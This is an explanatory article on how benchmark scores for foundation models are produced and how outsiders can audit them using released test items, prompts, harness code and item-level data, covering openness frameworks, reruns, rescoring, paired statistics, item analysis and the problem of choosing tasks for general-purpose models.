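# Evaluation datasets and third-party auditing of general-purpose base models

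## What is an evaluation dataset, and who uses it to audit a model?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data, such as a large share of the public web, that people can then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Developers usually announce a new model with a table of test scores, and buyers, researchers and regulators rely on those scores because few of them can run the tests themselves. An evaluation dataset contains the test questions or tasks, called items, along with the correct answers or grading rules used to produce a score. How far an outsider can check a score depends on how much of the dataset and the test record is public.

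### From one question to a reported score

In a hypothetical item, the question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the options are (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon, and (D) carbon dioxide. The answer key lists B.

A program called a harness gives the item to the model and scores the answer. It first wraps the item in a prompt, which is the full text that goes into the model. The prompt might open with an instruction and a few solved questions of the same kind, then give the atmosphere question and its options, and end with the word "Answer" and a colon. From this text the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Some harnesses compare the probabilities of the four letters and take the highest as the model's choice, while others let the model write freely and search its text for a letter. If the model gives B a probability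 of 0.62 and A a probability of 0.21, the first kind of harness takes B, compares it with the key and records a score of 1. Any other letter would have scored 0. The score doesn't record the probability, so a model that gave B a probability of 0.99 would also get a 1.

The harness repeats this for every item and then applies a metric, the rule that turns many item scores into one number. Here the metric is accuracy, the sum of the scores divided by the number of items:

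accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If a model answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly, the developer reports a score of 78%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of that score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a rival model at 79% is not clearly better. Many announcements also average scores over several tests, and the result depends on how the developer averages them. If the same model gets 50 out of 100 on a second test, the mean of the two percentages is 64%, while the pooled result, 830 out of 1,100, is 75%. Both averages are legitimate, but a reader can't tell from either one which questions the model got wrong. The 220 failures on the first test could be scattered at random or could include every question on chemistry.

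All of this is offline evaluation: the harness scores the model on a fixed set of items, away from live users. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, defines evaluation as the quantitative measurement of performance on a pre-defined task or benchmark, and argues that reporting standards have not kept up with the field's reliance on it. People compare models using benchmarks, each of which consists of an evaluation dataset, a procedure and a metric.

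Because the items are pre-defined, whoever picks them also picks a scenario, which is the use under test, defined by its task, domain, language and kind of user. The atmosphere item belongs to a school science quiz in English, and a high score on a thousand such items is weak evidence that a model gives good medical advice in Arabic. A related concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A set of recall questions like the atmosphere item has poor construct validity if a developer presents it as a test of scientific reasoning, even if the scores are calculated carefully.

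### Base models, post-trained models and products

Anyone reporting a score also needs to state exactly which model was tested. A base model is a foundation model that has only been through pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. It only continues text, so if it is given the atmosphere question alone, it may well produce a second quiz question, because quizzes on the web come in lists. Harnesses for base models therefore often put solved examples in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions, reason, refuse some requests or use tools, and it can usually answer the question alone.

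Most people only use post-trained models, inside products that add hidden instructions, content filters or a search engine. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) list a model's pre-trained weights (the numbers it learned in pre-training) separately from weights that a developer has tuned for a particular task or for safety. They also follow the EU AI Act in distinguishing a model from the system around it. A test of the base weights therefore doesn't test the later safety training or the filters in the finished product.

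### The parts that a developer or test-maker can release

The chain from item to average has several parts, and their owners can publish some while holding back others:

- The items are the questions or tasks themselves, here the question about the atmosphere and its four options.
- The answer key gives the correct response to each item or, where no single answer is right, the rules that a grader applies.
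- The prompts are the exact texts that went into the model, down to the instruction, the solved examples and the line breaks.
- The harness code is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the output.
- Item-level data are the record for each item of the prompt, the model's output and the score.
- The provenance of the items is their history: who wrote and checked them, from what source, when, and in which version.

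When a developer reports a score on a well-known public benchmark, outsiders can download the test items and answer key, but the developer may not have released the prompts, code or item-level data. Some test-makers instead publish their method and a few sample questions and keep the rest as a private test set, which is withheld from the public and from the developers of the models under test.

The usual reason for that secrecy is train-test overlap, also called contamination, which is the extent to which test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. If a web page with the atmosphere question and its answer was in the pre-training data, a score of 1 may reflect only memory of that page. Memorization hardly matters for this item, but it can make the score on a hard mathematics problem worthless. Provenance is useful in such cases because an item written after the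 developer collected the training data cannot have been in it.

### Who counts as an auditor

In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own model. In a second-party audit, the developer hires someone else to examine it. In a third-party audit, the examiner neither built the model nor was hired by its developer. Basdevant and colleagues use these terms when describing *Zero Trust AI Governance*, an August 2023 proposal by the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC. The groups preferred third-party audits, and wanted accredited auditors to assess foundation models before release, with standardised tests and full access to the data and to the model's programming interface.

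The labels can be hard to apply. The proposal would give a role to notified bodies, which in European product law are testing organisations that a state designates but that manufacturers usually choose and pay. Payment alone is therefore a poor guide to independence, and it seems more useful to ask who sets the scope of the audit and whether the developer can stop publication. Companies also tend to call any outside firm a "third party", including firms they pay to do the audit, which is second-party work by the definitions here.

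Auditors also differ in what they can access. The developer can access every part of the chain, and a contractor can access whatever the contract allows. A third party with no legal powers or special arrangement can access only what is public, so the release of evaluation data matters most to this group.

### The Columbia Convening's argument for release

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society to work out what "open" should mean for foundation models. It was already agreed that software is open when its source code is available under a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it. A model depends on much more than code, so the resulting paper, by Basdevant and colleagues, divides models into datasets, code and weights and describes what greater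 openness could achieve for each. The datasets include those used for evaluation, as well as those used for pre-training, fine-tuning and teaching a model which outputs people prefer.

Opening evaluation datasets can make it clearer what data the developer evaluated the model on. It can also let third parties audit the model and help researchers find and fix gaps in "evaluation procedures, benchmarks, and scenarios".

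The paper counts end users among those third parties, so its idea of an audit extends well beyond accredited firms. A nurse or a teacher of Basque can read the test items in her own field and notice that the answer key is wrong, or that the test leaves out what she needs, without running a model. Repeating the test is much harder, because it takes access to the same model, some computing power and the evaluation harness. She normally uses a post-trained model inside a product, while the published score may be for the base model.

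The same entry includes a parenthetical caveat that transparency about evaluation data can be "tricky to do reliably since base pre-trained models are general purpose". The wording leaves it unclear what is tricky. Uploading a file of test items is no harder for a general-purpose model than for a spam filter, so the caveat makes more sense if it refers to the evaluation itself, or to a complete account of it. A good sample of labelled mail covers a spam filter's single task, but a base model may be used to summarise contracts or tutor children in Tamil, and even a fully public list of its tests can omit the one that a given user cares about.

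Basdevant and colleagues describe evaluation prompts as samples from an evaluation dataset with added guidance, such as an opening line that casts the model as a legal expert. They argue that publishing the prompts would help others reproduce results and compare models fairly, since even spacing, punctuation and capital letters can shift a score. They report that some researchers consider publication optional because no official prompt exists, but they think results from tailored prompts cannot be compared meaningfully until developers disclose the prompts. The paper's diagram of a model's parts includes the evaluation code, or harness, but the appendix that explains the parts has an entry for prompts and none for the harness.

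The paper's two sentences on evaluation datasets are assertions, with no experiment or worked audit behind them. The same wording appeared earlier, in an appendix labelled an initial draft in Marda (2024), *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, a summary of the meeting from four weeks afterwards. The readout says that its examples highlight the benefits of openness and do not imply that openness has no risks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, later guidance from Canada's federal industry department, says that evaluators may need to withhold test sets at risk of contamination, safety-critical data and findings that would help an attacker. Basdevant and colleagues also leave open how to publish test data while protecting privacy and security, and what the minimum standards for a replicable evaluation should be. The three benefits are therefore best read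 as hypotheses about what release would achieve. Marda adds a condition relevant to all three, which is that some benefits depend on several parts being open together. Reproducing a result, for example, may require the code, data and weights.

*Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, by François, Yann LeCun, Mark Surman and others, is a new version of the 2024 paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Like the earlier version, it is descriptive and deliberately gives no definitive list of requirements for openness. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, the article's main ideas are that openness is a matter of degree, that people have to judge safety at the level of the whole system, and that no single level of openness is right for every system. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* gives much the same summary. These ideas were all in the 2024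 paper. Neither summary singles out evaluation datasets; the closest either comes is Mozilla's example of a system with open code but little documentation of how its developer evaluated it.

### Evaluation data in the Model Openness Framework

The Columbia paper's framework is descriptive and sets no rule about what a developer must publish. The paper refers readers to a scheme from the Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, which it treats as a normative layer on top of its own framework. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes, whereas indices of disclosure score them. Class III, "Open Model", is the lowest and requires the final weights, the architecture and some documentation, including evaluation results. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training and running the model, the evaluation code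 and the evaluation data. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, a full research paper and weights from intermediate stages of training. Every required part must carry an open licence except the training data, which can have any licence or none.

On this scale a developer can earn the lowest badge, Class III, by publishing a table of scores without any test data. White and colleagues concede that Class III lacks the transparency needed to confirm all of a producer's claims. Even in Class II, a developer that used a widely available benchmark need only describe it and give its version. That is sensible where the benchmark is public and stable, since another copy would add nothing. The framework requires developers to include in full any benchmarks they built themselves. However, that rule appears under evaluation results, a Class III component, while evaluation data as a separate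 component is compulsory only from Class II, so it is uncertain how much of its own test a Class III developer must publish.

White and colleagues treat item-level data least strictly. They say that developers "should" distribute the raw outputs of an evaluation so that others can verify it easily, but they generally write "must" for requirements, and no class includes raw outputs among its components. A release could therefore reach Class I even if outsiders could not see which items the model failed without rerunning the whole test.

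*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the European Union use the framework to reward developers who go beyond a minimum definition of open source. However, the badge that developers display is a first-party assessment. They declare their own class in a web form, no central authority awards it, and the framework relies on the community to dispute false claims.

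## What can an outsider check once the test data are released?

An outsider needs only the items and the answer key to look for mistakes in a test, but also needs the model and the harness to rerun it. Most other checks don't involve running a model and start from item-level data, the record of each prompt, output and score. The Model Openness Framework makes releasing this data optional.

| Check | What the outsider needs | Run the model? |
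|---|---|---|
| Read the test for errors and omissions | Items and answer key | No |
| Rerun the test | Items, key, prompts, harness code, settings and the same model | Yes |
| Rescore the answers | Saved outputs and answer key | No |
| Break the score down by topic or group | Item scores and a label for each item | No |
| Compare two models | Both models' scores on the same items | No |
| Measure how hard and how informative each item is | Many models' scores on the same items | No |

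### Reading the items and the key

The main obstacle for a subject expert who reads a test for errors is its length. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that test-makers rarely revise a benchmark after release. Reading also misses faults in the grading software. On one school mathematics problem they examined, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices in dollars and cents. That fault shows up only in the models' answers, so nobody could find it by reading the question and answer key.

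### Rerunning the test

A rerun is the most direct check on a reported score, and it needs the most material. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) show how a rerun can go wrong even when nearly everything is public. Every Eval Ever is a shared file format and public database for test results, which covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in May 2026. As a trial, the team tried to reproduce results published by HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford University, on their own machines. They tested three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks, which gave 42 comparisons.

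They matched the official and local records by a fingerprint computed from the full text of each prompt and its correct answer, then counted how often the two scores for an item were identical. The records matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons, which shows only that both sides had tested the same items. The scores agreed to varying degrees.

The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, a test in which the model judges whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and local runs used the same 1,000 ID numbers but had no items in common. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same procedure with the same random seed picked different product pairs. When the team reinstalled the old version, they recovered the official items. Anyone who had matched the records by ID number would have compared answers to different questions,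 probably without noticing.

The largest disagreement among the matched items was for Pythia on a test of reasoning in plain English. The harness cut off each answer at the first line break. Every answer in the official run began with one, so those answers were blank and scored zero. The local answers had some text and scored slightly above zero. The official run had apparently gone through a commercial hosting service, while the local run used different software.

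On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of scores agreed for each of the three models. The disagreement here is much less worrying, because under this recipe the model picks its words partly at random. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 98% when p is 99% but only 50% when p is 50%, so even a faithful rerun would fall short of 100% agreement. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since the official files held one answer per item and the local files held five.

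Several other comparisons showed smaller disagreements, mostly for Pythia. In these cases the model's answers differed, and the team could not tell whether the cause was numerical precision, how the software splits text into pieces, or something else in the setup.

Conditions for this rerun were favourable because the models were free to download and HELM had kept detailed records. Even so, the team had to search HELM's lower-level files to explain the blank answers, because the shared format did not hold enough information about the original setup. Most published results come with far less detail. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of records gave the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% named the service that ran the model. If a developer withdraws or changes a model that it offers only online, nobody outside the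 company can repeat the original test.

### Rescoring the answers

If the developer or test-maker has saved and released the model's outputs, an outsider can regrade them under a different rule without running the model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised its measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was identical.

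A public dispute over the Open LLM Leaderboard involved the same kind of problem. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the leaderboard and published models' raw answers. In the forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a user called SandInTheDunes passed on a comment from someone who had read those answers and found correct ones marked as invalid. The leaderboard's team replied that the model had ignored the answer format shown in the prompt's solved examples. They expected good models to follow that format, and they kept the requirement.

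Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the team later replaced the answer checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324 hard mathematics problems, or 4.66 points. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because they usually put the answer in a box notation that the old checker couldn't read.

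The raw answers were enough to establish the facts of this dispute, but not to decide which rule was right. The old rule was a mistake if the test is meant to measure only mathematics, but it was partly justified if the test is also meant to measure whether a model can copy a format from examples. Even then, it was poorly suited to a ranking labelled "MATH". A reader who disagrees with the test-maker's choice can use the raw answers to calculate the score under the other rule.

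### Breaking the score down by topic or group

An overall score can hide a serious weakness in one subject or language. To find it, an outsider needs each item's score and a label for its topic, language or other group. In the Hugging Face correction, scores rose by 8.27 points on algebra and 6.93 on prealgebra, well above the average for the whole test. The company attributes this to algebra answers often being sets or matrices, which the old checker handled badly.

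Small groups give noisy scores. For a model with accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 72% of 1,000 test items correctly, the standard error of that score is 1.4 percentage points. If only 50 of the items are in Tamil and the model also gets 72% of those right, the standard error for Tamil is 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, then runs from about 60% to 84%, so an outsider cannot say much about the model's Tamil from that test.

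Searching many groups for a gap also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% threshold for significance, one group on average will seem to differ by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can split results by subset and then corrects for the number of comparisons. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on.

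The formula above also assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a correction that adds a term for each pair of items in the same group. The term is large when the model tends to pass or fail those items together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An outsider can make this correction only if the release identifies which items belong together.

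### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 70% on the same 1,000 items. If only the averages are public, an outsider has to treat the two scores as independent and combine their standard errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.42² + 1.45²) ≈ 2.03 points

The gap of 2 points is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Now suppose that both developers release item-level data, and the outsider counts the items that each model got right:

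| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 680 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 260 |

The models agree on 940 items, and on the other 60 A wins twice as often as B. To use this information, let dᵢ be A's score minus B's score on item i, so that dᵢ is 1 on 40 items, −1 on 20 and 0 on the rest. The mean difference d̄ is still 0.02, but Miller gives its standard error as

SE_paired = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

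Here the sum is 59.6, so the standard error is √(59.6 / 999,000), or 0.77 points. The gap is now about 2.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The averages haven't changed. The paired comparison is more precise because an unusually hard item lowers both models' scores, so comparing them item by item removes the luck of which items were in the test.

The same averages could also come from a very different table. If A got 220 items right that B missed, and B got 200 right that A missed, the scores would still be 72% and 70%, but the gap would be just under one standard error even in a paired comparison. A reader who has only the two averages can't tell these cases apart.

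A related test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the items on which the models disagree. If neither model is better, each of these items is like a fair coin toss. In the first example, the probability of 40 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 0.7%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to detect damage from changes meant to make a model cheaper to run. They calculate that treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty about 2.2-fold in a typical case, where accuracy is about 50% and the two versions disagree on 10% of items. For one altered version of Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell by only 0.79%, but the probability of such a lopsided result by chance was about 0.002% under the item-level test.

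Developers who don't want to release every score can instead report the correlation between the two models' scores, as Miller encourages. He shows that the paired standard error can be calculated from this correlation and the two ordinary standard errors. In the first example the correlation is about 0.86, and reporting it would let an outsider recover the 0.77 points. However, the outsider would have to take the correlation on trust and could not use it to compare A with a third model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models on the same items.

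A statistically significant difference between two models' scores means only that the higher-scoring model would probably beat the other on more questions of this kind. It doesn't rule out that the higher-scoring model had seen the questions in training, or that the questions are poor.

### Checking claims that two models are equivalent

Outsiders sometimes need to check a claim that two models perform equally well. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then describe the loss of quality as negligible. They usually cite a small difference in average score, but that average can hide larger changes, because items the compressed model newly gets wrong can be offset by items it newly gets right.

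Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed one model by two different methods and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their averages differed by 0.58 points, but one version alone solved about 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved about 8.5%, the most extreme result of eight such comparisons.

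Singh's audit, dated August 2026, then examined whether a reader could check published claims of equivalence. Singh collected 17 claims from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation, and dropped one because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 sources provided item-level outputs for the tasks behind its claim, though three provided outputs for other tasks. None of the 16 specified in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, so Singh applied a margin of 2 percentage points to all of them.

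The missing outputs also limited the audit itself. The number of items needed to confirm equivalence depends on how often the two models disagree:

n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

Here d is the share of items on which the models disagree and m is the margin. The two constants set a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence when the true difference equals the margin, and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero. On MMLU, where compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of items, confirming equivalence within 2 points requires 2,164 items. On GPQA, a harder science test where they typically disagree on 4.8% of items, it requires 749. No source reported its own d, so Singh estimated it from similar models elsewhere.

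On those estimates, ten of the eleven claims with enough information to check rested on a large enough test, and the result for the eleventh depended on the estimate. The other five claims lacked the information needed for this check. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and several may well be true, but no outsider could confirm them. The audit is small and was done by one person, who used a language model to extract the details and then reconciled them by hand, so it can't establish how common the problem is across the field.

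### Measuring the items themselves

An outsider who has scores from many models can study the test as well as the models. The methods come from educational testing, where examiners routinely calculate two numbers for each question. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer the question correctly, so a high difficulty value means an easy question. Discrimination is the correlation between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. A good question has high discrimination because strong models tend to get it right and weak ones tend to get it wrong. If the strongest models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong.

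*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish such data by default. Its authors built OpenEval, a public archive, to show that this is feasible. The archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

The OpenEval team used the archive to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version intended to be harder and cleaner. They had scores from 66 older models on 567 MMLU items and from 72 newer models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro items had low discrimination, which supports its makers' claim to have removed noise. But some poor items remained despite expert review, and many others had become easy for the newer models. Part of the contrast may also come from differences between the two groups of models rather than between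 the tests. The measurements within MMLU-Pro were stable. When the team left out one developer's models at a time, the new values correlated with the originals at above 0.99 on average.

The archive can also give evidence about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One task in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests, has questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, which a model is supposed to answer by deduction from a few sentences about which animals fear which. The team looked for groups of items that the same models tended to pass or fail together, and found three. One group contained almost all the items with the answer "wolf", another contained all those with the answer "sheep", and the third contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. If the task measured only deduction, the animal in the answer shouldn't matter. Some models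 apparently tended to name particular animals, and their scores partly reflected that tendency.

A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro found four patterns, which seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall, more than school subjects. This finding is more tentative because GPT-5 proposed the descriptions of the patterns and the researchers then revised them.

Batzner and colleagues used a related method, item response theory, which puts model ability and item difficulty on a single scale. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). They found that puzzles from Wordle Arena, a word-guessing test, were generally harder than GPQA questions and varied more in difficulty, which suggests that Wordle Arena will distinguish between models for longer.

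Item statistics can also reduce the number of items people must read to check a large test. Truong and colleagues took the responses that HELM had published for nine benchmarks and looked for items whose scores had unusually low or negative correlations with the scores on other items. They gave the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark to reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged items. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it can flag a sound item that tests a different skill.

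The method also needs far more data than one developer can supply. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes. One developer's item-level data are therefore more useful when other developers release theirs for the same items.

### The cost of releasing item-level data

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that releasing the data is not a lot of extra work for developers, because every test run already produces the records and nobody has to run the model again. Someone still has to convert the files to a common format, check them and upload them. OpenEval and Every Eval Ever both provide software that automatically converts the output of common evaluation harnesses.

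Storage is a minor problem for ordinary tests. Singh estimates that the item-level outputs for a benchmark of a few thousand items take up a few megabytes. Tests of AI agents are harder to store because a full record may include every web page and computer command in a long task.

Rerunning tests costs much more than keeping their records. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model. Their estimates range from about $4,000, which they consider unrealistically low, to $368,000. These figures exclude agent tests and failed attempts.

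The objection is stronger for the shared archives than for individual releases, because somebody has to maintain the database, correct errors and answer contributors for years. The OpenEval team acknowledges this will take sustained funding. It also accepts that privacy, licences and the risk of contamination will sometimes prevent full release, and suggests delayed publication or access for registered researchers in those cases.

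A developer could also publish only an identifier and a score for each item. Outsiders couldn't rescore the answers, but they could still make paired comparisons and calculate each item's difficulty and discrimination. The identifier would have to be a fingerprint of the prompt's text, because the item numbers in the Entity-Matching test matched perfectly even though the questions were different.

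## Why is there no single right test for a general-purpose model?

An outsider who rescores a test, or compares two models on it item by item, accepts the test's choice of tasks. That is reasonable for a model with one job, because the job determines which cases belong in the test. A base model has no particular job, so someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Another reasonable choice may rank a different model first.

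### The missing population

Suppose a company wants to test a spam filter. The filter will meet the mail that reaches the company, so there is a definite population of cases. Let P be the distribution of that mail, and let s(f, x) be 1 if filter f classifies message x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants to know the average score over all of its mail:

R(f) = E[s(f, x)], for x ~ P

An auditor can estimate a spam filter's accuracy by labelling a random sample of messages by hand and comparing the filter's output with those labels. The estimate has a sampling error, and it goes out of date when spammers change their methods. But the filter has a true accuracy on the mail being sampled, so two auditors who sample the same mail separately should get roughly the same answer.

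For a base model there is at best a list of k tasks. Each task j has its own distribution of cases Pⱼ, its own scoring rule sⱼ and a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1:

R(f; w) = w₁R₁(f) + w₂R₂(f) + … + wₖRₖ(f), where Rⱼ(f) = E[sⱼ(f, x)] for x ~ Pⱼ

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) sets up the problem similarly, with a separate loss for each task and a set of weight vectors that users can choose from. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case where that set contains only one vector.

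Each Rⱼ can be as well defined as the spam filter's score, but nothing about the model determines the list of tasks or their weights. A law firm and a hospital will want different ones, and neither is mistaken. A developer with a popular chatbot could estimate weights from its usage logs, but those weights would reflect only one product's customers during one period. Other companies may adapt the same base model to uses that don't appear in any logs.

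A base model does have one task of its own, predicting text. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab (2021) consider testing a language model on this task by measuring the probability it gives to the next word in text it has not seen. They find that this measure can't compare models with different training objectives, and that it is only useful if it tracks something people care about more, such as the quality of what the model writes. They expect that link to fail as the abilities and settings under test become more varied.

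### A ranking that depends on the weights

Take two hypothetical models and three tasks: summarising contracts, answering medical questions and translating into Tamil.

| | Contracts | Medicine | Tamil | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 76 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 69 |

B leads by 1.7 points if the tasks count equally. For a law firm that gives contracts a weight of 0.6, A leads by 7. The gap between them is

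A − B = 20w₁ − 20w₂ − 5w₃

If medicine and Tamil share the remaining weight equally, A is ahead whenever contracts have a weight above about 38%. Both rankings are correct, and they would stay the same even if each task had a million items. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that scoring a fixed benchmark is a different goal from estimating performance on a wider population of tasks, and that running the same tasks more often can't correct an unrepresentative mix.

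Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the test-maker happened to divide up the tasks. Suppose the suite included a second contracts test, on which each model scored the same as it did on the first. The equal-weights average would then be 72.5 for A and 68.8 for B, so A would lead even though neither model had changed.

The Open LLM Leaderboard tested models on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the scores of 4,576 models there and found that two benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. An average that weights all six equally therefore counts nearly the same thing twice. When they dropped MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place. They also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even when they kept the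 weights fairly close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

These figures are about first place, the position most easily changed in any ranking with thousands of entrants. The overall order was much more stable. Without MMLU-Pro, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so about 97% of model pairs kept their order. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem before chatbots became common, showing that the relative performance of machine learning methods could change significantly with the choice of benchmark tasks.

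### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case against general benchmarks. It argues that a dataset offered as a measure of general ability fails for reasons similar to those that defeat a museum claiming to hold everything in the whole wide world. The title and the comparison come from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits such a museum. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and finally opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

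Raji and colleagues begin with the 1980s, when shared tests became common for speech recognition and machine translation. Anyone could check whether those tests reflected the practical task. They argue that "language understanding" and "visual understanding" are not practical tasks in that sense, so there is nothing equivalent to check a test against. If such tests measured general ability, Raji and colleagues would expect their makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability.

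Raji and colleagues found that the contents of popular benchmarks seemed to be chosen for convenience. GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues for English language tasks, then screened the 30 proposals largely on practical matters such as licences, awkward formats and room for improvement. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took almost all its categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that a bigger dataset wouldn't solve the problem, since it would still reflect somebody's choices about what to include.

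A separate objection to averages comes from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling irises apart, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom may want 99% or more, so the same score means different things on the two tasks. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because a good score on irises can still make up for a few misclassified poisonous mushrooms. A user with a requirement like that needs a minimum score on the mushroom task itself.

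Raji and colleagues want developers to use benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. They recommend studying broader abilities by other means, such as systematically designed test suites, audits and analysis of a model's errors.

The museum comparison is weaker on one point, because a sample can represent a whole without containing all of it. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country of 50 million if the pollster picks them at random from a list of everyone who lives there. The finite size of a benchmark is therefore a smaller problem than the lack of any such list for the tasks a general-purpose model may face. The details about GLUE and ImageNet matter less now that developers use other tests, but the lack of a list is as much a problem for the newer tests.

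### Broad suites, a common factor and prediction

One reply is to test the model on so many tasks that the choice of any one hardly matters, which is the aim of HELM and other large suites. Bommasani and colleagues see merit in this, since all the adapted versions share the base model and their combined performance reflects its quality, but they think it is probably not enough. Every task requires some adaptation of the model, if only a prompt, so a high score may be due to the model or to skilful adaptation. A suite also covers only abilities its makers thought of. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. It became known through direct work with GPT-3, and they argue that conventional task-based testing offered no clear way to find it.

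Another reply is that the weights don't matter much if models that do well on one test do well on them all, and there is good evidence that they do. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve tests selected from a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten tests from the same firm. Other studies that Zhu reviews found three factors or eight, partly because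 researchers use different rules for deciding how many to keep.

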